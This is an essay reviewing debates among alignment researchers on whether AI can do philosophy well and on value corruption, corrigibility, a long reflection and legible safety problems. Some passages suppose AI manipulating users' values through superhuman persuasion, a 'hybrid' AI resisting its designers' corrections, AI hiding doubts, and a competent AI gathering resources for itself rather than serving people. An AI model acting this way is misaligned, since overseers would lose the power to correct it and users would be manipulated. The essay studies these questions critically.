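Philosophers are starting to use AI. Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) includes Dan Kaufman's account of a year of online discussion about colleagues who have embraced it in their research. Clay and Ontiveros argue in a *Metaphilosophy* paper that AI could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did and will probably speed up its progress considerably. But the spread of AI among philosophers is weak evidence that it is good at philosophy, because a model that finds articles and tidies prose is useful even if its own arguments are poor. Testing whether AI leads philosophers to better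 conclusions would also require someone who can recognise which conclusions are better.

### Is philosophy a special case?

A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* thought Dai was singling out one instance of a general problem. The commenter argued that if people can tell an AI is bad at philosophy, they will not trust it with power, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. If they cannot tell, the problem is that training on human approval rewards outputs for looking good, and this applies equally to economic policies. The commenter thought solving that general problem would be more productive.

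Dai answered that a society can probably recover from bad economic policies. This is a reason to care more about mistakes in philosophy, but not to think they need a separate solution. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, gives a better reason to think so in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He points out that people can test a long-range forecaster on short-range forecasts. Ethics has no such substitute test, since even a consensus among philosophers may be wrong. A general training method could therefore pass every available test in other subjects and still leave its developers unsure whether it worked in philosophy.

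Human graders may also reject good answers. An interview published by Forethought discussed the risk that people will select against moral conclusions that seem "weird" and so lock in something mediocre.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. He thinks it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers rather than through isolated visionaries. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, posted on LessWrong by Strawberry Calm in April 2026, argues that if he is right, AIs that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small parts of a problem at once. Strawberry Calm wanted this view to be heard, but thought Dai was more likely to be right.

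Dai replied that mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of predicting data that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Dai asked why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less well.

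The challenge is fair, but feedback matters more than formal theories in making AI good at science. Scientists made discoveries for centuries before anyone thought of Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly. But a computer can check a formal proof, and an experiment can show that a prediction was wrong. Even if Williamson is right that philosophers and scientists reason in similar ways, AI could learn philosophy more slowly because mistakes in philosophy are harder to catch. Even the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gives reasons for optimism in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls the lack of verifiable answers the biggest part of the challenge.

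Carlsmith is also fairly hopeful that AI can do "human-like philosophy", meaning philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He thinks sufficiently advanced AIs will probably be capable of it by default, because an AI that is better than people at everything is better at this too. He worries more about whether such an AI will be disposed to do it, since it could know how people would extend their ideas to a new case and still do something else.

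There may be no objectively correct way to extend values. Carlsmith's example is whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. People who start from the same values may refine them differently and reach different verdicts, and may prefer their own way simply because it is theirs. Teaching philosophy to an AI would then be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

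He thinks people can build advanced AI without first solving philosophy or metaphilosophy. They could start with AIs that follow instructions and do not go rogue, then use them to work on much of the rest. He recommends training on the best human examples, especially those of people applying a principle to a new case for the first time, and studying what happens when AIs reflect on their own values in a contained setting. He also wants tools that show how an AI reached its conclusion. Records of people reasoning as they go could reveal some of what Dai calls the hidden state, which published papers mostly leave out.

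Dai welcomed the essay but thought it understated the difficulties. Human examples and ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and ratings may become unreliable when a superhuman AI optimises for them. An AI might look competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy. People also disagree so much that many of their ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce the whole mixture of traditions, perhaps with compromises, and Dai found none of these options attractive.

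Newcomb's problem shows how training an AI on expert ratings could go wrong. A very accurate predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will take that box alone and leave an open box containing $1,000. Players who take only the closed box end up richer on average, but many professional philosophers would take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Dai considers this bad philosophy. An AI trained on those philosophers' ratings might learn to take both boxes, and its graders would count that as success.

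Carlsmith and Dai disagree partly because they have different stages of AI development in mind. The claim that capability comes by default is most convincing for an AI that surpasses people at everything. Dai fears an earlier stage, when AIs surpass people at most things but lag in philosophy, and it is already too late to stop the transition to a world run largely by AI. Carlsmith accepts that people may need AIs to be good at philosophy before superintelligence arrives, and that achieving this early could take deliberate investment.

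Dai later saw one narrow way out of that stage, if the AIs realised that they were bad at philosophy and understood why this was a reason to pause. He thought they would probably lack this insight too, though giving it to them might be somewhat easier than making them good at philosophy.

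## Whether AI can safely leave the questions to people

If people cannot trust AI with philosophy, they can try to answer the questions themselves. Under route 5, AIs accept correction and protect their users while the users think. Under route 4, humanity delays settling space until it has thought for long enough. Both routes rely on human judgment staying sound in a world with powerful AI. In December 2018, Dai wrote two short posts about why that judgment might not stay sound.

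### Values that work only in familiar conditions

An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail on unusual ones. It can also fail on adversarial examples, which are photographs that someone who knows its weaknesses has altered too slightly for people to notice. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of such problems. He had thought of human failures as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases, but he now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, ill-defined range of situations and often behave badly outside it.

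An AI could push its user out of that range while trying to help. It might give people new powers faster than their moral ideas could develop, or offer them something far more addictive than today's games and social media. It might also find a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Suppose a user asks for the ethical view she would find most convincing, and the AI tests a million arguments on a model of her mind. The most convincing one may be an excellent argument, or it may be the one that best exploits a flaw in her reasoning. In the second case, the AI has caused value corruption, a change in her values that she would reject on good reflection.

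Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that people behave badly in some situations, but he asked what the comparison with machine learning added and thought the solutions available in the two cases were quite different. He said he still disagreed mildly with Dai about how important and tractable the various problems are, but he supported work on the problem of people behaving badly. He suggested finding out which pressures corrupt values, building AIs that are better at helping people work out what they want, and choosing safer default settings for technologies that could manipulate people.

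Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and notice when something is off. Explicit reasoning has also worked in surroundings very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. Dai replied that intuition and reasoning check each other, but can both be wrong in the same direction. He gave Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting this in others, and expected AI to do it better. Shah agreed, on balance, that some wrong arguments are probably extremely persuasive.

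Shah's point about history is a good reason not to expect people to go wrong as soon as life becomes strange. But it is little evidence of how they would cope with an opponent that could rehearse a conversation thousands of times before having it.

### Manipulation on purpose

In a world with many AIs, owners have a reason to use theirs to change other people's values, even if everyone else loses more than the owners gain. Dai thought it would be easier to train AIs to do this than to defend against it. An attacking AI can check whether its target has accepted the new values or started doing what the attacker wants, so it gets a clear result to learn from on every attempt. A defending AI has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference. A message about suffering on factory farms might be a rival's attempt to redirect a donor's money, or something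 the donor is glad to have learned, or both.

The donor could refuse all outside contact, even with friends, who might be repeating what an AI told them. But this would also cut the donor off from most of the conversations through which people improve their moral views. People with simple, fixed values are easier to protect because their AIs can block every change to those values, while an AI serving someone with complicated values and moral doubts has to allow some changes.

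Shah asked whether this was just one of many ways competing AIs could do harm, and preferred to avoid the competition itself. Dai answered that AIs might avoid conflict in general by merging into a single AI that served everyone's goals. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect how much power each side already had, and the contest over values would already have favoured people with simple values.

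### Would corrigible AI be enough?

Shah discussed this with Dai at length in 2019, in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, where he posted a draft of his planned comments on the argument for his AI alignment newsletter. He thought the problem was real and neglected, but was unsure how important it was. He was most optimistic that route 5 would "just work": researchers would solve alignment, and enough overseers, the people who train and supervise AIs, would care about getting philosophy right.

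Dai replied that route 5 also needed protection against accidental and deliberate value corruption, and that he had seen no plausible plan for this that avoided hard philosophy. Shah was very unsure about deliberate corruption, which he saw mainly as an incentive problem for policy to address. He was more hopeful about accidental corruption because he thought overseers who cared about philosophy would worry about their own values drifting, as many researchers already do. If they were cautious enough and made this worry clear to a corrigible AI, it would take care not to corrupt their values.

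Dai doubted that the overseers would be in charge. Companies that compete for customers have to build AIs that do what users want, and some users are reckless or have no interest in philosophy. The companies could agree to keep dangerous options from users, but the technology might leak, or somebody might reinvent it. If the overseers did keep control, their tremendous power could corrupt them.

Dai also pointed out that a cautious AI has to ask its overseer about whatever it is unsure of, and that the question itself may cause harm. For example, asking someone whether they would like to stop feeling guilt might begin to change their values before they have thought about whether the change would be good.

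Shah hoped that most power would stay with the overseers, and that governments or other institutions would stop users from seriously harming anyone but themselves. He agreed that the overseers' power was a problem. He suggested that the overseer and the AI first work out a theory of value corruption, and that the AI hold back any risky question until the theory was complete. He added that people can think of corrupting questions without AI.

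Holding back risky questions helps only if the AI can recognise them before it has the theory. With a rough list of subjects to avoid, it could identify some of them. But to develop the theory, the AI would have to ask the overseer which changes count as corruption, and this is hard to do without discussing those subjects.

Dai wanted people to work on other approaches as well, including metaphilosophy, which might let an AI tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Shah thought this work should only get easier once people had a corrigible AI to help. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself philosophy, so if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't help much either.

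Shah saw two ways to read the claim that AI could not help with metaphilosophy. It might mean that the subject is too hard, but that would be true whether or not people worked on it now, so it was no argument for starting early. Or it might mean that AI could not help because people had failed to start, which he saw no reason to believe. Dai later gave a better reason for starting early when he asked how people who had not solved metaphilosophy would know whether an AI was helping them or leading them astray. Even if AI eventually does most of the philosophical work, people need some standard for judging it before they accept the results.

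Both made concessions. Shah said that he had no good arguments for his optimism and had removed it from the newsletter, though he still felt it. The best reason he could give was that philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world over the past few centuries faster than technology had put people in situations their values couldn't handle. He acknowledged that if those centuries had corrupted people's values, people today would not notice.

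Dai conceded that his arguments were not conclusive and that someone might find a technical way around them within route 5. He also allowed that AI might become good at philosophy without anyone understanding how, since humans did. He objected to statements so confident that they would discourage people from exploring the other routes, but not to work on corrigibility itself.

### Undoing the damage

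In one of the 2018 posts, Dai suggested a "hybrid approach" to recovering from corruption after it happens. It relies on idealised humans, such as uploaded people living with others in a safe and familiar virtual world. Nobody outside can manipulate them, and they face strange situations only when they feel ready. The AI's final goal is to do what these people would want after thinking everything through.

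No early AI could compute this, so its designers give it a hint that it can serve the goal for now by learning from actual humans. Learning from them is only a means to that goal, so if they become corrupted, the AI may eventually be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out directly what the idealised humans would want.

Suppose a user has always valued her friends' freedom, but a rival's AI persuades her that she should rule over them. A merely corrigible AI would help her do it. A hybrid AI that had become powerful enough would recognise that her idealised self rejects the idea. It could then refuse to help or try to change her mind back, which Dai thought it might do by superhuman persuasion.

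Shah first objected that he would often trust people actually in a situation over idealised people reasoning about it from a distance. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable method of interrogation and quickly changed his mind after undergoing it. Christiano replied that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. Dai added that they could wait until they knew how to do so safely. Shah withdrew the objection.

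Christiano mentioned two other concerns that he thought had more merit. Idealised humans might conclude that they were living in a simulation and change their behaviour as a result, or they might look after themselves instead of the actual people they were meant to represent. Another commenter noted that if the AI only predicts what idealised humans would do, its predictions may be wrong, and the "idealised" people it predicts may then have worse judgment than real ones.

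The hybrid approach has a more serious difficulty. Dai wrote that the AI should resist any attempt by real humans to change its final goal, because they might already be corrupt in ways that it cannot detect. This protects people from their own later mistakes, but it also makes an early mistake by the designers very hard to correct. If they defined the idealised humans badly and then tried to fix the definition, the AI would have to treat this as possible corruption. They could keep the power to make changes for a trial period, but then anyone who corrupted them during that period could change the goal too.

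### A long reflection

Shah thought route 4 might get around the problem of corruption, and hoped route 5 could include it. In a long reflection, nobody has to hand the questions to an AI or settle them quickly. But the agreement to wait has to bind even those who later become able to settle space. People's values also have to survive the wait, so the agreement would need to cover manipulation as well as space settlement.

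A single defector might ruin the plan to wait by launching self-copying probes. After a long head start, the probes would be hard to recall, and they would claim resources that the people who waited had meant to share. Even a government that sincerely wanted to reflect would have a reason to launch first if it expected another government to launch. AIs could watch for launches, but whoever controlled those AIs would hold the kind of power that Dai feared would corrupt overseers.

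The length of the reflection matters a great deal. If, for illustration, there were a 1% chance each year that somebody broke the agreement, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a hundred years, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. A 90% chance of lasting a thousand years would require a yearly risk of about one in 10,000. Dai's view that a hundred years and a million differ little strategically is reasonable only if the risk falls close to zero once the agreement is in place, perhaps because AIs enforce it very reliably.

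The order in which developers build AIs could affect the chance of reaching an agreement. Dai gave the example of a world without nuclear weapons where somebody creates an aligned AI that is very good at designing them but only slightly better than humans at everything else. Nobody wants the weapons, but if several countries have the AI, they will probably get the weapons sooner. As one remedy, he suggested first building AIs that are especially good at coordinating, so that they could agree not to develop the weapons.

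A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which Dai posted in November 2025, proposed a kind of institution for reflection. After raising living standards everywhere, people would develop a test of philosophical competence, check it against outside assessments of known philosophers, and search the world for talent. Those selected would study the questions in isolation from public pressure. To keep them honest, the organisers could divide them into 20 groups, pick one group at random, and act on its conclusions only after 30 years.

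Another commenter thought the plan was open to corruption and would be unpopular. The random choice and the delay would make bribery less attractive, but a bad test would still tend to select philosophers who shared the outside assessors' mistakes.

### Problems that leaders can see

In that post, Dai discussed which safety problems to work on first. He argued that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while a "legible" problem, one they understand, appears unsolved. But they may well do so while an "illegible" problem remains unsolved, because they do not see it. Dai concluded that solving highly legible problems may do little good or even harm, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the others.

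Suppose researchers need four years to solve the problems that leaders know about, and six to solve a philosophical problem that leaders do not know about. Leaders release the AI after four years, which is two years too early. If the researchers solve the known problems in two years instead, the AI comes out four years too early. If they explain the philosophical problem well enough, leaders wait the full six years. This is why Dai thought making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

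Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". In reply to a similar objection, Dai said his argument could be restated in terms of whichever problems actually hold up a release.

This makes the logic hold, but in fewer cases. If competition determines when AIs come out, solving a known problem makes the AI safer without hastening its release. Explaining a hidden problem would not delay the release either, though it might lead somebody to solve the problem.

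Dai also reported Christiano's counterargument that solving a less legible problem may require working on a more legible one first. For instance, researchers may need to learn how to align current models before they can align much more capable ones. Dai questioned how strong that dependence was and asked whether some problems were even less legible than the one Christiano had in mind.

### Assistants without opinions of their own

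In the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the person who proposed isolating philosophers from public pressure had first argued that people could deal with most of Dai's philosophical problems after building a highly capable AI, as long as it was corrigible. The isolation was meant to address a drawback the commenter saw in this plan, that public pressure could force the AI's operators to replace its right answers with wrong ones.

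In a later post, Dai also questioned whether an AI can be both philosophically competent and fully aligned with humans. Nobody has solved metaethics, so a competent AI should be uncertain about the nature of values. If an objective morality exists, perhaps the AI should obey it when it conflicts with what people want. If an agent's real values are whatever it would endorse after ideal reflection, the AI's real values may differ from any human's. Dai thinks a competent human facing this uncertainty should gather generally useful resources and avoid moral catastrophes until the questions are answered. He argued that a competent AI would seemingly do the same on its own behalf instead of blindly serving people.

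Training the AI to stay aligned might damage its philosophical reasoning. It might become convinced that there is no objective morality, because that view makes serving humans easiest to justify. It might profess uncertainty but never apply it to its own values, or it might hide its doubts. Corrigibility has the same difficulty, because the AI would often have to accept correction from people who are wrong about very important matters. Dai said this had reduced his hope for AIs that are both aligned and good at philosophy, but he was still unsure by how much.

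The argument shows that a competent AI could not be certain that it ought to serve humans. The step from that uncertainty to gathering resources for itself is much weaker. People keep promises and obey courts without having settled metaethics, partly because they know their own judgment could be wrong. An AI with the same doubts might see human oversight as a way to avoid irreversible mistakes. But this reason weakens as the AI becomes better than its overseers at philosophy, which is the situation that worries Dai.

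One commenter suggested in reply that the work be divided among AIs. Some would do philosophy without seeing themselves as agents whose conduct was at stake, others would plan on behalf of people or institutions, and others would simply follow instructions. The commenter was not sure that this would remove the conflict.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety, defended a similar idea in 2025. He thought philosophical difficulty doesn't make alignment much harder, because developers should and probably will build corrigible assistants that don't try to impose philosophical views. An assistant could map a whole debate, setting out every position on a question, the most serious objections to each, the replies, and the objections to those replies. A human philosopher may spend a lifetime on one small part of such a map, and others cannot fully trust the result.

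Dai replied that the map grows exponentially, and nobody knows how much of it is needed to solve a problem. If every argument has three serious replies, a debate with ten rounds of replies contains 88,573 arguments. An AI might write them all in a day, but someone reading 20 a day would need about twelve years to finish. Philosophers who have read the same arguments also reach different conclusions. Many people would be tempted to let the AIs decide, especially if new technology kept raising urgent questions.

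An assistant could shorten the map by showing only the objections that matter, but choosing them takes philosophical judgment. The assistant would then influence the answer without stating a view. Thornley has himself found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, including following arguments and seeing what a view implies. Better models may do this well, but at least until people can check the AI's choices, the plan still depends on the philosophical competence it was supposed to make unnecessary.

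Thornley also doubted that philosophers could settle much beforehand. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to answer the main questions of ethics and metaethics, and convinced very few of his colleagues. Thornley added that in population ethics and decision theory, there are proofs that every possible answer has some unpleasant implication. Another commenter concluded instead that if the problems are this hard, people need to slow down AI development or they will not solve them in time.

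Thornley said he would agree if he thought solving the philosophical problems before transformative AI arrives would greatly improve the future, but he was more optimistic about waiting for AIs that could help. He also expected the world to push ahead even if ordinary technical safety problems were still unsolved. Dai found the situation alarming. He compared companies whose alignment teams have almost no professional philosophers to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. Thornley, however, knew of at least a few philosophers working on alignment at Anthropic.

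In the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai asked philosophers to explain the problems to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public, since trying to solve them directly is very hard and probably not the best use of philosophers' time. Thornley agreed that this would be valuable, mainly because it would make people more likely to use future AIs to solve the problems, but he did not expect it to slow anything down. Dai has also considered explaining the problems to the AIs. He wrote in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* that future AI advisers might understand the problems even if people in power never do, provided the advisers are good enough at philosophy.
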